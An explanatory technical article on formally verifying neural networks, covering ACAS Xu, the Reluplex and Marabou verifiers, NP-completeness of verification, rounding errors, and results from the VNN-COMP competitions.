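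Two FAA orders that took effect on February 26, 2026 set minimum performance standards for equipment that detects and avoids other aircraft, including a class of radar designed to support ACAS Xu, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems*. EUROCAE has also listed the next version of the ACAS Xu standard, ED-275A, as a draft with a target publication date of June 30, 2026.

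## Reluplex: deciding whether a network can break a rule

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, but before 2017 specialized tools had checked only very small networks, such as ones with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues wrote an algorithm that could often check networks the size of ACAS Xu's. They called it Reluplex, for "ReLU with simplex", because it extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear conditions.

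The team presented Reluplex at the 2017 conference on Computer-Aided Verification (CAV). In 2024 they received the CAV Award, which the conference gives each year for fundamental contributions to the field.

### Why a solver cannot try every case

A linear condition compares a weighted sum of unknowns with a constant, as in 2x + 3y ≤ 5. Computers can solve large systems of such conditions quickly. In a query about a ReLU network, the input ranges, the weighted sums that connect the layers, and the final comparison of scores are all linear. Only the ReLU units are not, because the graph of max(0, x) bends at zero.

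A case split removes the bend by assuming that a unit is active or inactive, since the unit is linear in either case. Once the solver has fixed every unit this way, it can decide the query with the simplex method.

Trying every combination works only for very small networks, because a network with n units has 2ⁿ combinations. The toy network from the first section has two units, so it has four combinations. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, and 2³⁰⁰ is a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues found that general-purpose solvers run into this exponential growth in practice.

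Some earlier researchers avoided the problem by checking a region of inputs so small that no unit changes state inside it. The query is then linear from the start, but the answer covers only that region. The close-ahead rule covers 300 feet of distance and a range of angles and speeds, and many units may be active in one part of that range and inactive in another.

### Two values for each unit

The simplex method keeps a trial value for every unknown, along with a lower and an upper limit. It starts with every value at zero, which satisfies the equations but may violate some limits, and then repairs the violations one at a time.

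To do this, it divides the unknowns into two groups. It can change the values of the free unknowns directly, while the equations determine the values of the dependent ones. If a free unknown is outside its limits, the method moves it inside and recalculates the dependent ones, a step called an update. If a dependent unknown is outside its limits, the method first makes it free by rearranging an equation, a step called a pivot. For example, rearranging a = x + y as y = a − x makes the dependent unknown a free and makes y dependent instead.

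A repair can push another unknown outside its limits, so the method may need many rounds. It stops with SAT when every value is within its limits, and with UNSAT when some dependent unknown is outside its limits and no free unknown in its equation has room to move in the direction that would help.

Reluplex adds the ReLU units to this scheme by giving each one two unknowns. The before-value is the sum that enters the unit, and the after-value is the number that it passes on. In the real network, the after-value always equals max(0, before-value). Reluplex lets a pair violate that condition for a time, just as the simplex method lets an unknown stray outside its limits. In the experiments, the search went as follows:

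1. Use pivots and updates to bring every unknown within its limits. If this is impossible, the current case has no solution.
2. Look for a pair whose after-value doesn't match its before-value. If there are none, stop with SAT.
3. Repair one mismatched pair by changing either value to agree with the other, then return to step 1.
4. If the same pair has needed five repairs, split on that unit and search the active and inactive cases separately.

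The answer is UNSAT only if every case fails. Katz and colleagues chose a limit of five repairs because it worked well in practice, but any fixed limit ensures that the search ends, because each pair can be repaired only that many times before a split settles it, and the network has a finite number of units. At worst, Reluplex splits on every unit and is no better than the obvious plan, but the hope is that most units never need a split.

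### A query solved without a split

Katz and colleagues demonstrate the algorithm on the toy network. They say its output always equals its input, but the network computes the absolute value of its input, x. The error does not affect the example, because the query only concerns inputs from 0 to 1, where x and its absolute value are the same.

The query asks whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. Write b₁ and f₁ for the before-value and after-value of the first unit, b₂ and f₂ for those of the second, and y for the output. The network requires b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂. Reluplex gives each equation an extra unknown that measures its error:

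a₁ = b₁ − x  
a₂ = b₂ + x  
a₃ = y − f₁ − f₂

All three errors have lower and upper limits of zero. At the start, the errors are the dependent unknowns, and all the other unknowns are free.

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| 1. Raise y to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ is 0.5 |
| 2. Pivot a₃ with f₁ and reset a₃ to zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ does not match b₁ |
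| 3. Raise b₁ to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₁ is 0.5 |
| 4. Pivot a₁ with x and reset a₁ to zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₂ is 0.5 |
| 5. Pivot a₂ with b₂ and reset a₂ to zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | None |

After step 5, the second unit has a before-value of −0.5 and an after-value of 0, so it needs no repair. The answer is SAT, with an input of 0.5 and an output of 0.5. Reluplex found it without splitting into cases by whether each unit was active.

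The search depends on which unknown the solver picks for a pivot. If it had changed f₂ instead of f₁ in step 2, the second unit would have an after-value of 0.5 and a before-value of 0. Raising the before-value to 0.5 makes a₂ equal to 0.5, and x is already at its lower limit of 0, so the solver has to put b₂ back to 0. The pair is mismatched again, and the solver could repeat these two steps forever. To prevent this, Reluplex splits on the second unit after five repairs. In the inactive case f₂ must be 0, so f₁ has to supply the 0.5, which leads to the solution in the table.

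### Ruling out cases early

Katz and colleagues sped up the search by tightening the limits as it ran. If the limits show that a unit's before-value or after-value must be positive, the unit is active in every possible solution. If they show that the before-value must be negative, the unit is inactive. Either way, the solver no longer needs to split on that unit.

For example, suppose the toy network has an input between −1 and 1, and the solver is looking for an output of at least 1.1:

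- The second unit's after-value cannot exceed 1, so the first unit must supply at least 0.1 and is therefore active.
- An active first unit passes on x itself, so x is at least 0.1.
- The second unit's before-value is then −0.1 or less, so this unit is inactive and passes on zero.
- The output therefore equals x, which cannot exceed 1, but the query requires at least 1.1.

Reluplex returns UNSAT without any splits. Bound propagation from the input alone could show only that the output is at most 2. Reluplex proves more because it also works backwards from the failure being checked.

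Tightening the limits takes time, and ordinary simplex programs do it sparingly. It was worth the time in Reluplex, where Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the units, the new limits made it unnecessary to split on the rest.

Another technique, conflict analysis, helps when a series of splits leads to a contradiction. Suppose the solver has made eight nested splits and then finds that an unknown's lower limit is above its upper limit. A simple solver would reverse the eighth split and try again. But if the contradiction follows from the fifth split, every combination of choices for the sixth, seventh and eighth will fail in the same way. Reluplex can discard those three splits and go straight to the other side of the fifth, which avoids trying up to seven more combinations.

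The paper also describes a shortcut for finding counterexamples. If a unit's before-value can range from −0.001 to 3, the solver can temporarily raise the lower limit to 0, which makes the unit active. Any counterexample it then finds is genuine, because it also lies within the original limits. If it finds none, there could still be one with a before-value between −0.001 and 0.

### How hard the problem is

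These techniques do not make every query easy. Checking a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means two things. First, if a counterexample exists, a computer can confirm it quickly by running it through the network. "Quickly" here means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Second, every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can be translated into this one. A fast method for all network queries would therefore also be a fast method for many problems in scheduling, packing and logic, for which nobody has found one.

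To prove the second part, it is enough to translate one problem that is already known to be NP-complete. Katz and colleagues used 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Their network has an input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes "not x" as 1 − x. For a clause with terms p, q and r, it computes

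1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + r))

The result is 0 if all three terms are 0, and exactly 1 if one or more of them are 1. The network adds up the results for all the clauses, and the query is whether the total can equal the number of clauses. A verifier that answers this query also solves the 3-SAT problem.

In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) examined and repaired gaps in the original proof. One gap concerned inputs between 0 and 1. If every input is 0.5, every term is 0.5 and each clause's terms add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true, even when no assignment of true and false values satisfies them all. Katz and colleagues had added a part to the network to force each input close to 0 or 1, but that part outputs 0 for an input of 0.5, and their query allowed that output. Katz and colleagues fixed this in their 2022 journal version.

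The other gap was in the first part of the definition. A computer can check a counterexample quickly only if its numbers are reasonably short, and the original paper gave no reason why they should be. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which units are active as evidence. Given that list, the query is linear, so a computer can solve it quickly. They also showed that if any counterexample exists, so does one with short numbers. The original claim therefore stands. They proved that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so using shallower networks would not avoid the difficulty.

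NP-completeness does not mean that verification must take exponential time. Whether NP-complete problems have fast solutions is the P versus NP problem, which was still open in November 2026, according to Lance Fortnow's post *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Many researchers had relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time on the hardest formulas with n variables, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a proof that uses a new algorithm. Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the algorithm's running time has an exponent of roughly n log log n / √(log n), which becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as the formula grows.

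This does not provide a faster network verifier. The algorithm applies to 3-SAT and its close relatives, and Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for problems that need too many extra variables when translated into 3-SAT. Neural networks probably have this difficulty, since the translation would have to represent arithmetic on about 13,000 weights as true and false values. The algorithm is also impractical for 3-SAT itself. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on any formula that fits in a computer's memory. Fortnow expects that it will never beat the standard conflict-analysis method in practical solvers.

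The worst case is a poor guide to how hard a particular network is to verify. Solvers for NP-complete problems often do well on the queries engineers ask, and only experiments can show whether Reluplex does too.

### Reluplex against existing solvers

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and Gurobi, a program for linear and mixed-integer optimization. They picked two ACAS Xu networks arbitrarily and wrote eight simple queries, each asking whether one of the scores could reach a certain value. Every solver had four hours per query.

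| Solver | Queries solved, out of 8 | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 34 minutes and 2 hours 43 minutes |
| CVC4 | 0 | None |
| Z3 | 0 | None |

Gurobi stopped at three because it ran out of time on every query that needed a split, though it was faster than Reluplex on queries it could solve without one. This fits the claim that Reluplex's advantage comes from avoiding splits. The comparison with the SMT solvers is less clear because they used exact arithmetic, which is usually at least ten times slower than the rounded arithmetic in Reluplex. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results partly to this and partly to their lack of direct support for ReLU units.

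All eight queries had the answer SAT, so the test measured how well the solvers find examples. Safety depends on proving that none exist, which is usually harder.

### Ten rules for the ACAS Xu networks

The main experiment tested ten rules, which Katz and colleagues call properties. In the table, "holds" means that the solver returned UNSAT, and "fails" means that it found a counterexample.

| Property | Rule | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
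|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | Holds on 41, timeout on 4 | 394,517 seconds (110 hours) for the 41 |
| 2 | In the same situation, clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Holds on 1, fails on 35 | 82,882 seconds (23 hours) |
| 3 | If the intruder is close ahead and approaching, the advisory is never clear of conflict | 42 | Holds on all | 28,156 seconds (8 hours) |
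| 4 | If the intruder is close ahead and flying the same way but slower, the advisory is never clear of conflict | 42 | Holds on all | 12,475 seconds (3 hours) |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is strong right | 1 | Holds | 19,355 seconds (5 hours) |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advisory is clear of conflict | 1 | Holds | 180,288 seconds (50 hours) |
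| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | None |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left, the advisory is weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | Fails | 40,102 seconds (11 hours) |
| 9 | If the intruder is nearby, the advisory is strong left even after a weak right | 1 | Holds | 99,634 seconds (28 hours) |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the advisory is clear of conflict | 1 | Holds | 19,944 seconds (6 hours) |

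Reluplex avoided most of the search for property 1. The 41 proofs took about 1.5 million splits, or roughly 37,000 per network, while the number of possible combinations has 91 digits. The deepest chain of splits in each network covered an average of 47 of the 300 units. The highest figure for any property was 69, for property 8.

Reluplex's running time depends heavily on how broad the rule is. Property 3, the close-ahead rule, has narrow ranges and took about 11 minutes per network. Property 6 covers distances from 12,000 to 62,000 feet and nearly all possible speeds, and took 50 hours for one network. Property 7 covers every direction, every heading and all distances up to 60,760 feet, and Reluplex never finished checking it. Katz and colleagues attribute this to the large range and the particular network. The pattern is awkward for safety work because broad rules are the ones engineers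 would most like to prove.

The short descriptions also make some of the rules sound broader than they are. Property 4 requires the intruder's relative heading to be exactly zero, so the proof doesn't cover an intruder whose heading differs by even a tenth of a degree. Properties 3 and 4 leave out three of the 45 networks, the ones for encounters in which the previous advisory was clear of conflict and the aircraft have at least 60 seconds before they lose vertical separation. A turn may be unnecessary in those encounters, which is presumably why the researchers left those networks out. Properties 5 to 10 each cover a single network, and a proof for one network doesn't apply to the other 44.

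Reluplex found a real fault in the network when it checked property 8. In this property, the intruder is behind the aircraft and to its right, flying in nearly the same direction, and is far enough above or below that the two have 100 seconds before they lose vertical separation. If the system has just advised a weak left turn, it should either repeat that advice or report clear of conflict. Reluplex found an input for which the network gave some other advisory, which also differed from the original table's. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

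### When the rule is at fault

Property 2 covers cases where the intruder is more than ten miles away and flying at no more than about 40 miles per hour, while the ownship is flying at about 780 or more. "Clear of conflict" seems like obviously good advice in these cases, so the rule says it should not have the worst score. The property failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but Katz and colleagues later judged the behavior acceptable.

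The rule did not account for the previous advisory, although the designers wanted successive advisories to be consistent. The researchers tested it only on the 36 networks that apply when the last advisory was a turn. These networks tend strongly to repeat the last advisory, so they can advise a turn even when the intruder is far away. Property 8 does account for the previous advisory, since it allows either clear of conflict or a continued weak left turn.

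A counterexample shows only that the network and the rule disagree, and people must then decide which is wrong. For property 8, Katz and colleagues could decide by comparing the network with the table it was meant to copy. For property 2, they give a plausible explanation but no such comparison, and accepting the explanation means that the original rule no longer protects against anything. It would be safer to write the exception into a new rule, for example that the advisory for a distant intruder must be either clear of conflict or the same as before, and run the solver again. Katz and colleagues report no such check, so they have not ruled out other, less acceptable behavior in the same situation.

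Properties 1 and 2, which cover exactly the same inputs, also show that a proof can guarantee less than it seems to. Property 1 holds on 41 networks and property 2 fails on 35, so even if all four timeouts on property 1 are among those 35, at least 31 networks satisfy property 1 and violate property 2. In these networks, the score for clear of conflict never exceeds 1,500, but for some inputs every other advisory scores better. The system chooses an advisory by comparing scores, so a limit on one score doesn't guarantee that it will advise clear of conflict when an intruder is distant.

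### Small changes to the input

The ten properties came from knowledge of what a collision-avoidance system should do. Local robustness is a more general kind of rule, which requires only that the network's decision stay the same when its inputs change slightly. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same advisory for every input x′ that satisfies

‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ

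This means that all five inputs may change at once, each by up to δ. The inputs have different units, so δ presumably applies after they are scaled to comparable sizes.

The researchers tested five values of δ at each of five arbitrary points for one ACAS Xu network. "Same" in the table means Reluplex proved that the advisory never changes, and "changes" means it found a nearby input with a different advisory. Times are in seconds.

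| Point | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same (57) | Same (609) | Changes (24) | Changes (239) | Changes (135) |
| 2 | Same (5) | Same (57) | Same (285) | Same (1,167) | Same (5,880) |
| 3 | Same (1) | Same (53) | Same (99) | Same (436) | Same (863) |
| 4 | Same (7) | Same (656) | Changes (1,168) | Changes (977) | Changes (2) |
| 5 | Same (6) | Same (221) | Same (1,331) | Same (4,344) | Same (14,560) |

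The proofs take longer as δ grows, as they did for the broader properties. At point 5 the time rises from 6 seconds to about four hours. The time to find a counterexample doesn't rise steadily with δ, because the solver can stop as soon as it finds one. At point 4 the search took 2 seconds for the largest δ, where there are more counterexamples to find, but nearly 20 minutes for a δ half that size.

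An engineer can repeat the test with different values of δ to estimate how large a change the network tolerates. At points 1 and 4, the limit is between 0.025 and 0.05. The acceptable limit depends on the point, because a collision-avoidance system has to switch from one advisory to another somewhere, and near such a boundary a small change in the inputs should change the advice. Katz and colleagues therefore expect engineers to set a threshold for each point individually.

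Results at five points also show little about how the network behaves elsewhere. Katz and colleagues proposed a stronger test, global robustness, which covers all inputs at once. The solver receives two copies of the network with slightly different inputs and looks for a case in which any of their scores differ by more than a set amount. For an ACAS Xu network, the solver would have to handle 600 units instead of 300, with no small region to limit the search. They could complete such proofs only for small networks.

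## Marabou: a general verifier and how far to trust it

In 2019 Katz, Barrett and others released Marabou, a verifier written from scratch around the Reluplex algorithm. It handled only ReLU units and units that output the largest of several values, and it made little use of a network's layered structure. In *Marabou 2.0* (2024), Wu, Isac and colleagues describe a much broader program that no longer uses Reluplex's repair procedure by default. Most of them worked at Stanford or the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and one also worked for the Japanese company NRI Secure. The Stanford Center for AI Safety helped fund the work.

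### Limits for a whole network

Marabou 2.0's network-level reasoner records the network's layers and computes bounds from one layer to the next. These bounds can settle, for example, whether y can reach 1.5 in the toy network y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with x between −1 and 1.

The simple interval bound propagation in the first section shows only that y is at most 2, because it does not track how the two units are related.

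Linear bounds keep that connection by describing each limit as a formula in x. The graph of max(0, x) is flat from −1 to 0 and then rises to 1. A straight line joining its two ends never falls below it, and the same is true of max(0, −x):

max(0, x) ≤ (x + 1)/2  
max(0, −x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

Adding the two cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1. This limit is exact, since y equals 1 at both ends of the range. The verifier therefore returns UNSAT without splitting any cases.

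For any unit whose incoming sum b can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line is

max(0, b) ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l)

The lower limit can be any line αb with slope α between 0 and 1. A unit that is active or inactive throughout the range needs no approximation.

Linear bounds are not always enough. Consider another small network, z = max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 0.5), and ask whether z can reach 0.5 over the same range of x. The true maximum is 0.25, at x = 0.25. Subtracting a unit calls for a lower line, and the best slope, α = 0.25, shows only that z is at most 0.625. A split on the first unit settles the matter:

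- If the unit is inactive, x is zero or negative, both units pass on zero, and z is 0.
- If it is active, it passes on x exactly. With α = 0.5 for the other unit, z ≤ x − 0.5(2x − 0.5) = 0.25.

Neither case allows 0.5, so the answer is UNSAT after one split. Combining bounds and splits in this way is called branch and bound. The most successful verifier of this type is α,β-CROWN, developed by a team now based at the University of Illinois. The α refers to the slopes, which the verifier adjusts automatically to tighten the bounds, and the β to the way it includes the assumptions from splits in those bounds.

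Marabou offers seven ways of calculating bounds and uses linear bounds by default. It recalculates the bounds whenever the search reaches a new state and passes them back to the solver.

### Reducing the total violation

When the limits don't settle a query, Marabou has to search for a counterexample. Reluplex repaired one mismatched unit at a time, and repairing one could create a mismatch in another. Its replacement, DeepSoI, works on all the units together. "SoI" stands for "sum of infeasibilities", a measure of how far the current values are from satisfying every condition.

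As in Reluplex, each unit has a before-value b and an after-value f. The solver keeps f at or above both 0 and b. The unit is then correct if f equals b (active) or f equals 0 (inactive), so its violation is the smaller of f − b and f. DeepSoI tries to reduce the sum of these violations to zero.

"The smaller of" is not a linear expression, so DeepSoI chooses one of the two terms for each unit. A solver for linear problems can then minimize the sum quickly. If the minimum is zero, every unit is correct and the values form a counterexample. Otherwise DeepSoI changes some of its choices, partly at random, and tries again.

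Suppose we query whether the first toy network can output at least 0.5. If DeepSoI starts by treating both units as inactive, the sum to minimize is f₁ + f₂. The query requires this sum to be at least 0.5, so it cannot reach zero. If DeepSoI then treats the first unit as active, the sum becomes (f₁ − x) + f₂. It reaches zero at x = 0.5, f₁ = 0.5 and f₂ = 0, so the answer is SAT.

If the sum stays above zero, Marabou splits on the unit with the largest estimated effect on the sum. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI is guaranteed to converge on a solution if one exists and consistently outperforms the Reluplex procedure in experiments.

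Researchers are still looking for better ways to choose splits. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study verifiers that look ahead to the effects of possible splits before choosing one. Their method can work with any branch-and-bound verifier. Their coauthors include Katz, Barrett and Huan Zhang, who advises the α,β-CROWN team.

### More processors and more kinds of unit

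Marabou can share a query among several processors in two ways. In "split-and-conquer" mode, it divides the query into independent parts and divides them again as processors become free. If the network has ten inputs or fewer, Marabou normally divides the input ranges, so for an ACAS Xu network one processor might take the nearer half of the distances and another the farther half. In "portfolio" mode, every processor works on the whole query but makes different random choices, since one set of choices may happen to lead to an answer quickly.

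Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries, using one processor core and a one-hour limit. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Its median peak memory use was 57 MB, down from 604 MB. The time for one query about a robot's navigation network fell from 1,763 seconds to half a second, but the time for another rose from 17 seconds to 71.

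Marabou 2.0 accepts 12 kinds of nonlinear constraint, but it does not treat them all equally well.

| Kind of constraint | Can case splits settle it? | Can Marabou certify the proof? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, maximum, absolute value, sign, "either-or" conditions | Yes | Yes |
| Rounding, clipping to a range | Yes | No |
| Sigmoid, tanh (smooth S-shaped curves) | No, but Marabou can refine its approximation step by step | No |
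| Softmax, products of two unknowns | No | No |

The constraints in the first two rows consist of straight pieces, so a finite number of splits makes them linear. A sigmoid is curved everywhere, so splitting can't make it linear, and Marabou may return no answer for a network that uses one, however long it runs.

### Checking a job scheduler

This flexibility let researchers use Marabou on Decima, a neural network that decides the order in which a shared computing cluster runs jobs. Decima is a graph neural network, so its input is a set of items and the links between them.

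The researchers checked whether Decima is "strategy-proof," meaning that a user cannot get a job scheduled earlier by misrepresenting the resources it needs. Suppose a job needs ten machines and its owner claims it needs four. If the scheduler favors small jobs, the lie moves this job forward and delays honest users' jobs.

The rule compares the decision based on the true requirement with the decision based on a false one. For a given job profile, running the network gives the first decision. Marabou can then treat the claimed requirement as an unknown and check whether any false value gets the job scheduled earlier.

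The usual file format for neural networks cannot easily represent a graph neural network, so the researchers wrote Decima and the rule as constraints in Python. Marabou derived a layered structure from these constraints and could then use it to calculate limits. This let the researchers check Decima's original design instead of a simplified one.

Wu and colleagues report that the property held for the vast majority of the job profiles they examined but failed for some. Each proof covers the false claims its query allows, but only for one profile, so the proportion might differ on a real cluster with a different mix of jobs. The failures are more conclusive, because a single successful lie shows that Decima is not strategy-proof.

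### When "proved" is wrong

Someone writing out a network by hand can also copy a weight incorrectly, so that the verifier checks a slightly different network. A false counterexample is easy to detect by running the real network on it, but a false proof can't be detected this way. Bugs in the verifier and rounding errors can also produce false proofs.

Rounding matters because computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A network adds up thousands of products, and two programs may add them in different orders. If the scores for two advisories are almost equal, the verifier and the aircraft's computer could get different answers about which is lower.

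Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) that an attacker can exploit this. They searched for inputs that a complete verifier would wrongly certify as robust, and found small changes to those inputs that altered the network's decision. They also built networks that caused an incomplete verifier to give false results. The second attack is especially worrying for certification, because a network's supplier may want it to pass.

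Rounding also caused problems in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers that began in 2020. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. When verifiers disagree, the organizers accept a claim that a network fails only if the counterexample works. A false proof can therefore earn points if no competitor finds a counterexample.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that some counterexamples broke the rule on one machine but not on another. The organizers therefore calculated the results twice, once with an exact check and once with an allowance of one millionth. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that the two rankings differed only in the order of fifth and sixth place.

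The number of answers counted as wrong changed much more, from 62 with the exact check to 495 with the allowance. SobolBox accounted for 437 of the 495. It samples a network's behavior, and according to its description, its UNSAT answers are unsound. For the other verifiers together, the number rose from 7 to 58.

Many of the additional errors may not be real, because a check that allows some leeway tests a slightly different rule. A proof that the toy network's output never exceeds 1 is correct. But an input of 1 gives an output of exactly 1, which a check with a millionth of leeway would count as a failure.

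The organizers changed the rules for the next competition, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the specified range, and a fixed version of one program calculates the output. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still earns its points, but the organizers don't use the counterexample to mark a rival's proof as wrong. These rules make the scoring repeatable, although the organizers acknowledge that the rules cannot settle which answer is right in borderline cases.

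An engineer can avoid many borderline cases by proving a slightly stricter rule. For the close-ahead rule, the stricter version could require the score for clear of conflict to be at least 0.001 above the lowest score. Rounding could then reverse the result only if its total effect exceeded that margin. Some verifiers also allow for rounding in their own calculations. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers.

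To catch bugs, the competition includes problems whose answers the organizers or proposers know in advance. One set turns 3-SAT formulas into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their proof of NP-completeness. Half of the formulas have a solution. Another set, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples placed where standard search methods tend to miss them.

In 2026, 8 of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as wrong. The count includes missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate, a new tool with 955 such answers, had a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. The count also leaves out any false proof that nobody managed to refute.

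### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can make its UNSAT answers easier to trust by supplying a certificate, a record that a much simpler program can check. Marabou's certificates rely on the Farkas lemma, which states that if a set of linear conditions has no solution, multiplying them by suitable numbers and adding the results gives an obvious contradiction.

The toy network provides an example. The query asked whether f₁ + f₂ could reach 1.5, and the linear bounds can be rewritten as

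2f₁ − x ≤ 1  
2f₂ + x ≤ 1

Multiplying each by ½ and adding them gives f₁ + f₂ ≤ 1. The query requires f₁ + f₂ ≥ 1.5, which contradicts this. The certificate consists mainly of the two multipliers. A checker can confirm the result with a few sums, regardless of how the verifier found the multipliers.

The checker must also confirm that the two bounds hold for ReLU units when x is between −1 and 1. Marabou's certificates include the new limits on individual values that it has derived from the units, with separate evidence for each. If the proof involved case splits, the certificate is a tree with a set of multipliers for every final case.

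Wu and colleagues report that Marabou produced certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, the first time anyone had done this for these networks. Some of the other 67 presumably needed no certificate, because the rule fails and a counterexample is enough to show it. The certificates contained more than 1.46 million final cases. Marabou's own checker confirmed all but at most about 150 of them, and a trusted SMT solver confirmed the rest. Producing and checking the certificates increased the running time only modestly.

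In 2024, certificates did not work with parallel solving, and a formally verified checker was still under development. Even a perfect checker would only confirm that the rule follows from the constraints. It could not detect an incorrectly copied weight or a rounding error in the aircraft's computer.

Another obstacle is the size of the certificates, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) is about reducing it. Ladner and colleagues also cite recent work on producing proofs, both by the developers of the verifier NeuralSAT and by a group that includes Katz. The competition's organizers want to eventually require a proof with every UNSAT answer but had not done so by 2026.

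### Marabou among its rivals

Marabou came second in VNN-COMP 2023, solving 594 problems, while α,β-CROWN solved 721. It did best among the verifiers that ran only on ordinary processors. α,β-CROWN uses graphics processors, which can calculate bounds for many cases at once. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Marabou performs worse than such tools on larger networks.

Marabou did not enter the competition in 2025 or 2026. α,β-CROWN won every competition from 2021 to 2025, according to slides by its developers, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*. It won again in July 2026. The table shows the top five in the main part of the 2026 competition, where the highest possible score was 2,400.

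| Verifier | Score | Problems solved, out of 3,373 | Answers counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, the same Bak who studied ACAS Xu with Tran, created Vibecheck, a newcomer, in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It combines several established techniques with a branch-and-bound solver that may be new. Vibecheck solved more than 3,000 problems without a recorded error, which is good evidence that it works well but does not prove that it is sound. A certificate would be useful, as it would for a verifier written by hand, because people would then need to trust only the checker.

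Competition rankings are an incomplete guide to which verifier to use. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, finds that the best verifiers tend to complement one another. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many problems that the other did not.

The strongest argument for Marabou is the range of questions it accepts. Vehicle, a language for stating and proving properties of systems that contain neural networks, uses Marabou as its default verifier because Marabou's constraint format is richer and more flexible. The competition's format could not describe rules involving several networks until a new version came out in 2026.

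### How large a network can be

The competition's networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but parameter count alone is a weak predictor of how hard a network is to verify.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the query allows to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor drone | 275 | 6 | The drone's state, within a ring-shaped region |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Distance, angles and speeds, within ranges |
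| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Every pixel value, by up to 1/255 of its range |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | From one pixel to the whole image |

Most of the verifiers failed on the smallest network in the table, a drone controller. They had to prove that the controller is stable, which involves modeling how the drone responds. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems, but no other verifier proved any. α,β-CROWN also solved all 194 problems in a set of networks for databases and other computer systems, some of which have 37 million parameters.

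One reason is that only units that are active for some allowed inputs and inactive for others require approximations or splits. If only one pixel can change, most of VGG16's early units receive the same numbers as before, because each depends on only a small patch of the image. Most of its 138 million parameters then add no difficulty. If every pixel can change, far more units can be either active or inactive, and their approximations accumulate from layer to layer.

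A tool called ReluSplitter demonstrates this effect by rewriting a network so that more units are uncertain but the outputs stay the same. The rewritten network obeys the same rules but is harder to verify. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems in a set that included such networks, while PyRAT solved 94 and NNV solved 57.

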